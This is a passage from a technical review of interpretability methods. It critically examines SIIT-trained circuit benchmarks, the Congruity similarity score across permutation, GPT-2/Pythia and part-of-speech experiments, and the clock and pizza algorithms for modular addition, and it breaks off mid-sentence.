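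The new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, where compiled networks usually have one or two. The researchers align each compiled MLP with the MLP in the same layer of the new network, and each compiled head with a randomly chosen head in that layer. The remaining components are outside the circuit. Training then minimises three losses, which a later version of the method adds together:

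$$\mathcal{L}=w_1\,\ell\big(N(b\mid C\leftarrow s),\,H(b\mid V\leftarrow s)\big)+w_2\,\ell\big(N(b\mid U\leftarrow s),\,y_b\big)+w_3\,\ell\big(N(b),\,y_b\big).$$

Here $H$ is the compiled network, $N$ is the new one, $b$ and $s$ are two inputs, and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$. The notation $V\leftarrow s$ means that the network runs on $b$ but takes the value of $V$ from its run on $s$. The function $\ell$ measures how far apart two outputs are.

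The first loss trains a component $C$ to have the same effect on the output as the compiled variable $V$ aligned with it. In the example program, let $b$ be x, a, c, x and let $s$ be a, x, c, a. When the compiled network runs on $b$ but takes `is_x` from $s$, which is 0, 1, 0, 0, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The new network must give the same output when it runs on $b$ but takes the activations of its corresponding MLP from $s$. The third loss trains the network to give correct answers without interventions.

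These two losses make up the older method, interchange intervention training, which never tests the components outside the circuit. Suppose a network should compute $3x+2$ and its one aligned component does so. A second component could add $x$ to the output and a third could subtract it. Every answer would be correct and every swap on the aligned component would give the expected result, even though two other components affect the output. An additional loss, called the strictness loss, prevents this by swapping the activations of a component $U$ outside the circuit and penalising any departure from the correct answer for $b$.

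If only one outside component is swapped at a time, another could take over its role. The later version therefore picks each outside component with 50 per cent probability and swaps all the chosen ones at once.

### Does the planted circuit survive training?

Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they passed every validation swap, inside and outside the circuit. They then measured how often swapping each component changed the output. In 11 of the 16 models, swapping any component in the circuit changed essentially every output. No component outside the circuit changed more than 9 per cent of outputs, and most changed none. In models trained without the strictness loss, some components outside the circuit had large effects. The labels were not perfect, since the circuit for a program that copies its input included a component with no measurable effect.

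Replacing all the components outside the circuit at once is a harder test. When the researchers replaced them with their average activations, the classification models kept between 63 and 100 per cent accuracy. The accuracy of the model for the "fraction of x" program fell to zero when answers had to be within 0.05 of the correct value. It was 84 per cent with a tolerance of 0.25, which is loose for a number between 0 and 1. These failures do not prove that the circuit is wrong, because average activations can put a network into a state it never normally reaches.

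Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, instead replaced signals from outside the circuit with activations from other real inputs. They tested ten of the larger classification circuits, which gave the same answers as the full models 97.33 to 100 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the planted circuits determine nearly all of those models' answers. The evidence is weaker for models that output numbers.

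Setting outside components to zero often changed the output, sometimes in most cases. This may be partly because the strictness loss allows these components to make a constant contribution, which zeroing removes. Constant contributions matter little for linear CKA, which subtracts each column's mean. The strictness loss limits how outside components affect the output, but they can still write activations that vary with the input and that later layers don't use. These activations are a bigger problem because they affect a representational score despite playing no part in the algorithm.

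The trained networks resemble ordinary ones more closely than the compiled networks do. For the "fraction of x" program, Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of one MLP matrix with those of a normally trained network. The divergence between the two distributions was 0.16 for the SIIT network and 6.87 for the compiled one, where 0 means identical. This comparison covers only the spread of the weights, so it does not show whether ordinary training would find the same algorithm. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that it can in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They extracted programs from small trained transformers, and often recovered simple ones from networks that also handled inputs longer than those in training.

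### Many implementations of one program

SIIT makes grouping a real test because it fixes what the aligned components do but lets much else vary. A tester can change the random starting weights, the number of layers and heads, the width, and which heads belong to the circuit. The new network can also encode a variable differently from the compiled one, as long as swaps have the right effect. Sun and Toneva used SIIT to make 100 implementations of each of their six permutation-detection programs, starting each implementation from a random transformer with at least as many layers and heads as the compiled version.

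The label applies only to whole components. Gupta and colleagues did not constrain how a head performs its role, so two heads with the same role can differ in how much of it depends on where they attend and how much on what they copy. A low similarity score for such a pair therefore counts as a grouping error only if heads are grouped by their role as whole components.

Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench, a collection of 86 models, nearly all trained from compiled programs, to test methods for finding circuits. It is less suited to testing similarity scores because most of its models compute different functions, so a score could tell them apart by their outputs. The mechanisms are also very small. Khan, Kohli and colleagues labelled the components in 84 of the circuits and found an average of 1.94 per circuit (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic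 Interpretability?*, 2026). Tan, Maynard and colleagues found that 48 of the models had the same circuit as one of 8 others (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026). This can happen when programs apply one function to each token. For example, a network that looks up squares and one that looks up cubes can each use a single MLP.

Making new implementations can also be difficult. Tan and colleagues applied SIIT to 30 further programs and kept only 8 of the resulting models. One program did not compile in time, and 21 trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. Larger circuits take longer to train. Gupta and colleagues' models usually took 1 to 8 hours on one graphics processor, but *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports 70 hours for a six-layer model that identifies which person in a sentence receives something.

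Newer tools build algorithms into transformers in other ways. *ALTA* (2024) provides another language and compiler, though its compiled networks also cover only a small part of the possible weight settings. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a method for writing weights without an intermediate language or compiler. Two others put the algorithm inside an existing language model. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains the model to reproduce a compiled network's representations, while *A CPU Inside an LLM* writes exact circuits into the weights without any training. Inserting different algorithms for the same task into copies of one language model would produce pairs with the same size and most of the same weights. But the rest of the model would probably dominate any similarity score computed over a whole layer, so the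 copies could look almost identical despite their different algorithms.

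## Testing scores on six programs for one task

Sun and Toneva tested a procedure called Congruity on the 600 networks they had trained with SIIT, 100 variants for each of six programs. Congruity estimates whether two networks share an algorithm by comparing the distance between them with the distances among variants of each.

### Six ways to recognise a permutation

The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, contains every number exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote four programs that sort the list and two that look for repeats, which is enough because ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no repeats must include every number. The table shows how each program would handle two shorter lists.

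| Program | Steps | 3, 1, 4, 2 (yes) | 3, 1, 3, 2 (no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sort, subtract neighbours, check that all results are equal | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | Sort in descending order, add each number's position (from 0), check that all results are equal | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| 3 | Sort, interleave with the reversed list, add up the pairs, check that all results are equal | 5, 5 | 4, 5 |
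| 4 | Sort, check that odd and even numbers alternate | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| 5 | Look for two equal numbers, then add neighbours and check that all results are equal | no repeat | 3 repeats |
| 6 | Replace each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, look for two equal counts | 2, 0, 3, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 1 |

As written here, the programs do not all compute exactly the same function. Program 1 accepts a list of ten 5s, because all the differences are zero. Program 3 accepts five 1s and five 10s, because every pair adds up to 11. Lists whose pairs all add up to 11 outnumber true permutations by almost nine to one, but they make up only 0.3 per cent of all possible lists, so they would rarely appear in a random sample.

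The 100 variants of each program all reached at least 96 per cent accuracy. Sun and Toneva do not report how many of the test lists were permutations, which makes this figure hard to interpret. Only 3.6 million of the 10 billion possible lists are permutations, so a network that always answered "no" would be right 99.96 per cent of the time on random lists. SIIT gives some protection against this, provided the training lists included enough permutations. Swapping a permutation's sorted list into a run on another list should change the answer to "yes", and a network that always answers "no" would fail that test.

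### How Congruity works

Congruity takes two networks, A and B, and a distance $d$ between representations. In outline, the procedure is:

```
s = 0
repeat n times:
    draw two variants of A, called a and a2
    draw two variants of B, called b and b2
    if d(a, a2) <= d(a, b): s = s + 1
    if d(b, b2) <= d(b, a): s = s + 1
return 1 - |s/n - 1|
```

Each round has two checks. The first adds a point to $s$ if a variant of A is at least as close to another variant of A as it is to a variant of B. The second does the same with A and B swapped. After $n$ rounds, $s$ is between 0 and $2n$.

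If $n$ is 100, there are 200 checks. When A and B run the same algorithm and their variants cover the same range of networks, a variant of B is effectively another variant of A. Each check is then equally likely to go either way, so $s$ is about 100 and the last line returns about 1. If a network's own variant is closer in 135 of the 200 checks, the result is $1-|1.35-1|=0.65$. If it is closer every time, $s$ is 200 and the result is 0. Values of $s$ below 100 also reduce the result, so an $s$ of 65 gives 0.65.

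An $s$ of 100 can also arise when the two sets of variants are easy to tell apart. If A's variants form a tight cluster and B's are scattered around it in many dimensions, any two variants of B will usually be further from each other than from the cluster. A's checks then all add a point and B's add none, so Congruity is 1. A milder version occurs in the earlier invented example with six networks, where the B networks pass every check and the A networks pass 7 of 18, which gives a Congruity of 0.61. Reporting A's and B's checks separately would reveal such cases.

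The variants also have to differ from one another. If a network's variants all had identical representations, comparing the network with an exact copy of itself would produce a tie in every check. Each tie adds a point to $s$, so $s$ would be 200 and Congruity would be 0.

For $d$, Sun and Toneva join the representations from all of a network's layers into one wide table and measure how well a linear map can turn one network's table into the other's:

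$$d(X,Y)=\max\Big(\min_{\|A\|\le 1}\lVert XA-Y\rVert,\ \min_{\|B\|\le 1}\lVert X-YB\rVert\Big).$$

The conditions $\|A\|\le 1$ and $\|B\|\le 1$ mean the maps can rotate, shrink or discard directions but cannot stretch any. Taking the larger of the two errors means each network must be recoverable from the other.

We can apply this distance to the four-input example used for the common scores, taking the square root of the sum of squared entries as the norm. Rotating the table gives a distance of 0. Deleting the second column gives 2, because no map can restore the missing column. Tripling the first column gives 4, because a map that cannot stretch values cannot reproduce the larger ones. The distance therefore detects the lost column, which CCA missed, but it penalizes the rescaling more, even though a later layer could undo it. In their experiments, Sun and Toneva estimated the distance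 with a linear regression. A regression with no limit on stretching would ignore the rescaling.

### Results for the 600 networks

Congruity was high when both sets of variants came from the same program. Sun and Toneva conclude that the variants' representations are approximately equivalent up to a linear map, but this doesn't follow, because each check is then equally likely to go either way, whatever the distance measures. A distance that responded only to width, or one that returned random numbers, would also give a Congruity of about 1.

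These same-program results therefore do not test grouping. To test it, one could split a program's variants into two pools that differ in a nuisance factor, such as network width, and check whether Congruity between the pools stays high.

Comparisons between different programs are more informative. Congruity averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. If a program's own variants were usually the closer ones, this corresponds to their being closer in 199 of 200 checks. Network size might explain some of the separation. No variant has fewer layers than its compiled original, so if the sorting programs compile to deeper networks, the two groups would differ in depth as well as in algorithm. But depth and width varied so much among the variants that size alone is unlikely to have produced an almost perfect split.

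The average among the four sorting programs was 0.43, or about 157 of 200 checks. This average may cover the whole four-by-four block of results, which includes four comparisons of a program with itself. If so, and if those four are about 1, the average for pairs of different sorting programs would be 0.24, or 176 of 200 checks.

Sun and Toneva suggest that such intermediate values could measure how closely two algorithms are related. The ordering makes sense, since the four programs share a sorting step and SIIT trains every variant to carry it out. The size of the number is harder to interpret, because congruity counts how often a network's own variant is closer, not by how much. If its own variant is closer in every check, the result is 0 whether the other algorithm is slightly or completely different.

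Making the variants more diverse can also raise Congruity between two programs that haven't changed. If variants of one program are 2 to 4 units apart and the other program's variants are always 5 units away, Congruity is 0. It rises if we add larger networks, so that variants of the same program are sometimes 8 units apart. Sun and Toneva note that many mechanisms in their larger variants may contribute nothing to the planted algorithm, so some of the 0.43 could come from this extra capacity.

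Six programs are also a small sample for testing whether sorting programs resemble one another more than they resemble counting programs, and training more variants doesn't enlarge it. Two of the six programs count duplicates, and there are 15 ways to choose two programs from six, so even a perfect separation could not have a p-value below 1/15, or about 0.067, in a permutation test. Sun and Toneva computed confidence intervals from 20 bootstrap samples, but intervals for a given pair of programs cannot show how the result would vary with other programs or tasks.

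### A set of variants compared with a single score

A raw distance of 5 between two networks means little unless we know how far apart networks with the same algorithm usually are. It is fairly good evidence of different algorithms if changing the seed, width and depth typically moves a network by 2 units, but no evidence if those changes typically move it by 6. Congruity includes this comparison, while a single value of linear CKA or Procrustes distance does not.

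The value of 0.01 means that, for almost any network in the test, another variant of its own program was closer than a variant of a program from the other group. A single cut-off might still fail to sort all the pairs correctly, because a wide network with large activations could be far from every other network, and a small one close to every other, even if each is always closest to variants of its own program. We also can't tell how much of the success is due to the linear distance, because Sun and Toneva did not report raw scores on the same networks as a baseline.

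A bigger limitation is that the experiment relied on a supply of networks already known to run each program. Someone comparing two ordinary trained networks has only those two. In that case, Sun and Toneva propose making variants by altering components that have no causal effect on the network's behaviour. They reason that such changes leave the algorithm intact, and that finding irrelevant components is easier than working out what the relevant ones do. The choice of permitted alterations also sets the level of detail at which Congruity compares the algorithms.

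Altered copies of one network keep its depth, its width and most of its weights, so they may be much closer together than separately trained variants. If so, two networks that run the same algorithm could get a Congruity near 0 just because they started from different random weights. Conversely, if altering irrelevant components changes the activations a lot, the copies could be so far apart that a network with a different algorithm seems no further away.

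The 600-network experiment did not test this way of making variants. One could test it on the same networks by treating each network's program as unknown, altering the components outside its planted circuit, and checking whether Congruity still recovers the right groups.

### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and Toneva also prove what they describe as necessary and sufficient conditions for two networks to share an algorithm. They define the distance between two algorithms as the largest gap between any implementation of either one and the nearest implementation of the other. The sufficient condition is the inequality given earlier, by which similar representations imply similar algorithms if each algorithm's implementations are not too spread out.

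The proof needs several assumptions:

- The two networks' outputs differ by at most $\Delta$.
- The distance between implementations depends only on a fixed set of observable quantities, which the representations determine up to a small error.
- At least one implementation of the second algorithm fits the first network's architecture and has a well-behaved representation there.
- A linear map can predict the output from each layer's representation, and the representation from the output, with an error of at most $\delta_1$ for one network and $\delta_2$ for the other.

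The last assumption is hard to satisfy with small errors. A permutation detector's output is "yes" or "no", but its early layers must distinguish many lists that have the same answer. No linear function of the answer can reproduce those layers accurately, so $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ have to be large, which weakens the guarantee.

The necessary condition is that algorithms with similar implementations have similar representations. If the distance between the algorithms is at most $\varepsilon$, then

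$$d_{\text{repr}}\le \varepsilon\,(L+1)+\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta,$$

where $L$ limits how much a small change in a circuit can change its representation. In principle, a large enough $d_{\text{repr}}$ would show that two networks run different algorithms.

But the other assumptions already keep $d_{\text{repr}}$ from getting that large. One can map the first network's representation to its output with an error of at most $\delta_1$, move to the second network's output with an added error of at most $\Delta$, and map that to the second representation with an error of at most $\delta_2$. So $d_{\text{repr}}$ never exceeds $\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$, which is one of Sun and Toneva's own lemmas. The inequality therefore holds even with $\varepsilon=0$, whatever algorithms the networks run, so no measured distance could violate it and rule out a shared algorithm.

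A third theorem connects these quantities to Congruity. It gives a lower bound on the probability $p$ that a network's own variant is closer:

$$p\ \ge\ 1-P\big(d_{\text{own}}>\kappa+\epsilon\big)-P\big(d_{\text{other}}<D-\epsilon\big).$$

Here $d_{\text{own}}$ is the distance between two implementations of the same algorithm, $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to an implementation of the other algorithm, $\kappa$ is the first algorithm's spread, $D$ is the distance between the algorithms, and $\epsilon$ is any positive number.

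This bound needs an extra condition. If two algorithms are identical, so that $D=0$, and representations of their implementations never differ by more than $\kappa$, then both probabilities on the right are zero. The bound would make $p$ equal to 1, but by symmetry $p$ is one half. The argument works if $D$ is greater than $\kappa+2\epsilon$, meaning that the gap between the algorithms exceeds the spread within the first. Congruity should then be low when both algorithms have compact, well-separated sets of implementations. This helps explain the near-zero values, but it does not guarantee low congruity for networks whose spread nobody has measured.

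### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva next applied Congruity to trained language models, using circuits published by other researchers as labels. The task was indirect-object identification, in which a model given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The models came from the GPT-2 family, released by OpenAI in 2019, and from Pythia, an open suite of models that share their architecture and training setup but differ in size.

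*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes the GPT-2 algorithm in three steps. Some attention heads detect that one name occurs twice. Inhibition heads then write a signal that steers later heads away from the repeated name. Finally, mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Merullo and colleagues found this circuit in GPT-2 medium, after other researchers had found it in GPT-2 small. The labels for Pythia come from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which reports broadly the same algorithm in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

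Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with the outputs those heads produce when the two names in the sentence are swapped. Average Congruity over 200 sentences was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between families. Two pairs from different families had raised Congruity: Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva have not established why, but suggest that similarities between the heads that copy the name might be responsible.

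Family and label coincide completely in this test, so any measure that distinguished the families would give the same pattern. Differences in activation scale might be enough to produce it. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 768 activations per position, far more than the 200 sentences. If each sentence contributes one row to the table, an unrestricted linear map could turn one model's table into almost any other with no error. Some limit on the map must then account for the differences in distance, and a limit on stretching would make families with differently scaled activations look far apart even if they ran the same algorithm.

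The high values within families are also hard to interpret. The published labels cover only two GPT-2 models, small and medium, so half of that family's results would be self-comparisons if the average includes them. It would be surprising if a much larger model were as close to GPT-2 small as a copy of GPT-2 small with a few heads altered. That could happen if the altered heads write a lot into the residual stream, or if nearly all of one model's checks add a point and almost none of the other's do, but the combined score doesn't show which.

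The labels depend on the level of detail. At the level of the three steps, the two families run the same algorithm, so a Congruity of 0.13 between them would be a grouping error. But the published analyses report a finer difference in the heads that lower the probability of names that have already appeared. In the original GPT-2 small circuit, these heads hurt performance by suppressing the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong one.

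However, this difference does not divide the models by family. Merullo and colleagues found that the corresponding head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name, makes it less likely, and contributes more to the model's preference for the right answer than any other head. In this respect, GPT-2 medium resembles Pythia rather than GPT-2 small. This might help explain its raised Congruity with Pythia-160M, but not the other exception, which involves GPT-2 small. Pythia-160M also differs from the larger Pythia models because its circuit has no heads that specialise in detecting duplicate tokens. A sufficiently detailed description would therefore separate models within both families.

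Circuit discovery adds further uncertainty. Tigges and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80 per cent of a model's performance, and they note that there is no definitive way to check that a circuit is complete. Components outside such a circuit may still contribute to the algorithm, so altering them could change the algorithm that the variants are supposed to preserve. According to *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, researchers rarely test whether a published circuit reappears when they train the same architecture again.

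The Pythia models could support a better test of grouping, because researchers can examine checkpoints from many points in training. In Pythia-160M, one of the heads that copy the name stopped doing so after about 30 billion training tokens. When a head stopped performing such a role, other heads took over, and the measured importance of each step in the algorithm stayed stable. A checkpoint from before such a change and one from after it would belong to the same family and appear to use the same algorithm, but with different heads. A score that tracks algorithms should show that they are similar.

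### Comparing two tasks inside GPT-2

In their last experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 handles two tasks. In one, the model sees examples such as "tree:noun" and "run:verb" and must label a new word with its part of speech. In the other, it predicts the next token in 100 sentences of web text. They located the attention heads that matter most for labelling words, averaged those heads' activations, and compared the average with the model's representations just before various kinds of token.

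Congruity with part-of-speech labelling was 0.48 over all tokens and about the same for articles and prepositions. It was higher, with medium effect sizes, for closing brackets and quotation marks and for punctuation that ends a sentence. Sun and Toneva had expected this because predicting these tokens depends mainly on grammar. But nobody has independently established that GPT-2 uses the same mechanism to predict these tokens and to label parts of speech, so the result is more an application of Congruity than a test of it.

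The baseline of 0.48 is also a reason not to compare Congruity values across experiments. If the values were comparable, labelling parts of speech and predicting arbitrary tokens would be more closely related than two programs that both begin by sorting a list.

Two tasks studied by Merullo and colleagues would make a better-labelled comparison, because the steps they share are at least documented. One task is indirect-object identification, and the other is naming the colour of an object described earlier in the text. In GPT-2 medium, 25 of the 32 most important heads for the colour task were also among the most important for indirect-object identification. The main difference was that the colour task used three heads that point to the right answer in place of the three inhibition heads that steer the model away from the wrong one.

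## Modular addition: the clock and pizza algorithms and how networks are labelled

The labels for GPT-2 and Pythia came from circuits that researchers had found in these models, which are too large to describe completely. Networks trained on modular addition also have to be reverse-engineered, but they are small enough that researchers can write a formula for their outputs and check it on every possible input.

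The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $p-1$ and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. Zhong and colleagues used $p=59$, so 50 + 20 gives 11, and there are 3,481 possible input pairs. They trained one-layer transformers on a random 80 per cent of the pairs and kept the networks that got every remaining pair right. For each input, a network outputs a score, called a logit, for each of the 59 possible answers $c$. Its answer is the $c$ with the highest logit.

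During training, the network learns an embedding for each number, which is the list of activations that represents it at the start. In the networks discussed here, the embeddings form circles. On one circle, the number $a$ sits at

$$E_a\approx(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi f}{p},$$

where the frequency $f$ is a whole number. With $f=1$, the numbers follow one another around the circle like hours on a clock face, and with $f=17$, each number is 17 places on from the one before. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

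In 2023, Zhong and colleagues compared two kinds of transformer. In Model A, attention is constant, so the attention layer adds the two embeddings in fixed proportions. Model B has ordinary attention, which can depend on the inputs. They concluded that Model A runs the pizza algorithm and Model B the clock algorithm. (One sentence in their paper swaps the two names, but the rest is consistent.) Two 2025 papers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues), argue that both kinds of network run the same algorithm.

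### The clock algorithm

The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs. Coordinates cannot simply be added to do this, but they can be multiplied:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

The network then compares the resulting point with the position of each possible answer on the circle. The logit for $c$ is

$$\cos w(a+b)\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\sin wc=\cos w(a+b-c),$$

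which is 1 when $c$ is the correct answer and lower otherwise.

With one circle, the correct answer's logit is only slightly higher than the next best. When $f=1$, for example, the correct answer gets 1 and the next number along gets $\cos(2\pi/59)\approx 0.994$. Several frequencies widen the gap, because a wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer's logits add up to 3, while the best wrong answer's add up to about 1.94.

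In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) discovered the clock algorithm in a transformer with ordinary attention. (Grokking is a jump in accuracy on new inputs long after a network has memorised its training examples.) Their main network used $p=113$ and five frequencies, and a weighted sum of five clock formulas explained 95 per cent of the variance in its logits. Removing those frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it.

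### The pizza algorithm

A network with constant attention cannot use attention to multiply its inputs. The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint of the two embeddings instead:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint's direction depends on half the angle $w(a+b)$, so the network has to double that half-angle. It also has to account for the factor in front, which can be negative and put the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

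Absolute values solve both problems. They remove the sign, and they approximately double the angle because

$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t.$$

The two sides are equal at every multiple of 45 degrees and never differ by more than about 0.17. If the midpoint is $(x,y)$ and $t=w(a+b)/2$, then

$$|x|-|y|\approx\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b).$$

Doing the same with axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine:

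$$\frac{|x+y|-|x-y|}{\sqrt2}\approx\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\sin w(a+b).$$

Comparing this point with each answer's position, as in the clock algorithm, gives the logit

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

This is the clock logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. An MLP layer can easily compute absolute values because $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, where ReLU, the layer's nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with 0.

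Trained networks use many more than two terms. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that each neuron in a constant-attention network responds to midpoints in one direction and contributes to the output at twice that angle. If the neurons' directions are spread evenly around the circle, the sum of their contributions approximates an integral that equals $\tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c)$. In their main network, the error was 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency. Only 100 of the 151 networks they trained had matching input and output frequencies in all the neurons they counted.

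In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the absolute value is the important part of ReLU. They trained a simpler network that adds its two inputs at the start, with $p=23$, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with the absolute value but fell to about 4 per cent, roughly chance, when each neuron passed its input on unchanged.

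### One answer, two pairs of inputs

With $p=59$, both 8 + 6 and 51 + 22 give 14. The table shows the steps for each sum on a circle with $f=1$, where neighbouring numbers are 6.1 degrees apart. The steps use the pizza formula without the error in the doubling step.

| | 8 + 6 | 51 + 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles of the inputs | 48.8° and 36.6° | 311.2° and 134.2° |
| Sum of the angles, less any full turn | 85.4° | 85.4° |
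| Clock logit for 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock logit for 14 minus logit for 15 | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |
| Midpoint | (0.731, 0.674) | (−0.020, −0.018) |
| Pizza logit for 14 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Pizza logit for 14 minus logit for 15 | 0.0056 | 0.00015 |

The clock algorithm treats 8 + 6 and 51 + 22 identically. The pizza algorithm does almost as well on 8 + 6, but 51 and 22 are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre. The midpoint's direction is still correct, but the gap between 14 and 15 is about 37 times smaller than for 8 + 6. A small error elsewhere in the network could therefore change the answer.

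Using several circles helps because they are weak on different pairs. Model A's main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. From the formula, the first should be weakest when $a-b$ is 26 or 33, the second when it is 10 or 49, and the third when it is 2 or 57.

Model A also has three further circles, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. Each has twice the frequency of a main circle and adds a term proportional to

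$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c),$$

where $w$ belongs to the main circle. This term gives the correct answer most support when the inputs are opposite each other on the main circle. It makes only a small difference to the trained network's accuracy, which is 99.7 per cent without the accompanying pizzas and 100 per cent with them.

### Evidence from Models A and B

According to the two formulas, the logits for correct answers should depend on $a-b$ in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues found a clear dependence on $a-b$ in Model A and no such pattern in Model B.

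They then isolated individual circles by keeping only two principal components of the embeddings (the directions in which the embeddings vary most). Model A's accuracy fell to zero for particular values of $a-b$, as the pizza algorithm predicts, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on $a-b$. With one circle, Model A got 32.8 per cent of all pairs right. With the first six components, which form three circles, Model A got 91.4 per cent right and Model B got 100 per cent. This is stronger evidence than the logit pattern alone because the researchers changed the network and the two algorithms predicted different results.

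Model B's isolated logits varied with $a+b$, which the clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the network adds the angles accurately but reads out the answer imperfectly when it has only one circle.

For each of Model A's isolated circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The clock formula's figure is fairly high because the two formulas overlap a lot. If all angles are equally common, each explains $8/\pi^2\approx 81$ per cent of the variance in the other. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) obtained the same value on synthetic logits in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. The pizza formula would therefore have explained only about 81 per cent of the variance in an exact clock's logits, so 99 per cent is good evidence for the pizza formula.

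This result depends on the isolation step. When Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete logits of a constant-attention network, the clock formula explained 98 per cent and the pizza formula 86. They traced this to a second, doubled frequency in the neurons, which strengthens the logits where the pizza algorithm is weak and so hides the dependence on $a-b$. When they kept only the part of the logits that comes from the absolute-value component of ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent and the clock formula 85. A good fit between the clock formula and a network's complete logits, such as the 95 per cent that Nanda and colleagues reported, is therefore weak evidence against the pizza algorithm.

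### Two statistics for labelling networks

Zhong and colleagues wanted to label many networks automatically, so they turned two of these differences into numbers.

**Gradient symmetricity** compares how a logit responds to small changes in each input's embedding. Write $Q_{abc}$ for the logit of answer $c$ on inputs $a$ and $b$. For a set $S$ of triples $(a,b,c)$, the statistic is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients:

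$$s_g=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\cos\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right).$$

Zhong and colleagues computed $s_g$ on 100 random triples. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so changing either embedding has the same effect and $s_g$ is 1. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The gradients of the clock logit with respect to the two embeddings have angles $w(c-b)$ and $w(c-a)$, so their cosine similarity is $\cos w(a-b)$, which averages to 0 over all pairs.

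**Distance irrelevance** measures how much the correct logits vary among pairs with the same difference. If $L_{i,j}$ is the correct logit for inputs $i$ and $j$, then

$$q=\frac{\frac1p\sum_{d}\mathrm{std}_i\,(L_{i,i+d})}{\mathrm{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})},$$

where std is the standard deviation and $i+d$ is taken modulo $p$. A value of 0 means that the difference between the inputs fully determines the correct logit, and a value near 1 means that it has almost no influence.

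| | Exact pizza | Model A | Exact clock | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 100% | 99.37% | 0% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | undefined | 0.85 |

Distance irrelevance is undefined for an exact clock because every correct logit is the same, so both standard deviations are zero. A real clock network gets a high value only because its small deviations from the exact algorithm are mostly unrelated to $a-b$. The statistic does not depend on the size of these deviations, so a network very close to an exact clock could get a low value if its deviations happened to depend on $a-b$.

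Model A's gradient symmetricity is also limited evidence of its algorithm. With constant attention, the two embeddings enter the network almost entirely through their sum, so the gradients will be nearly symmetric whatever the later layers do. High symmetricity is better evidence in a network with ordinary attention, because that architecture does not impose it. Model B's gradients are clearly asymmetric, with a symmetricity of 33.36 per cent, though this is well above the 0 expected from an exact clock.

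When the statistics disagree, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding evidence for the pizza algorithm and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out the clock algorithm. They define the pizza algorithm by its output pattern rather than by a particular circuit, because any symmetric combination of the two circular embeddings contains the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$. The label "pizza" is therefore fairly coarse, and two pizza networks may double the angle in different ways.

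### Varying attention and width

To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained networks between the two designs. They replaced each attention matrix $M$ with

$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J,$$

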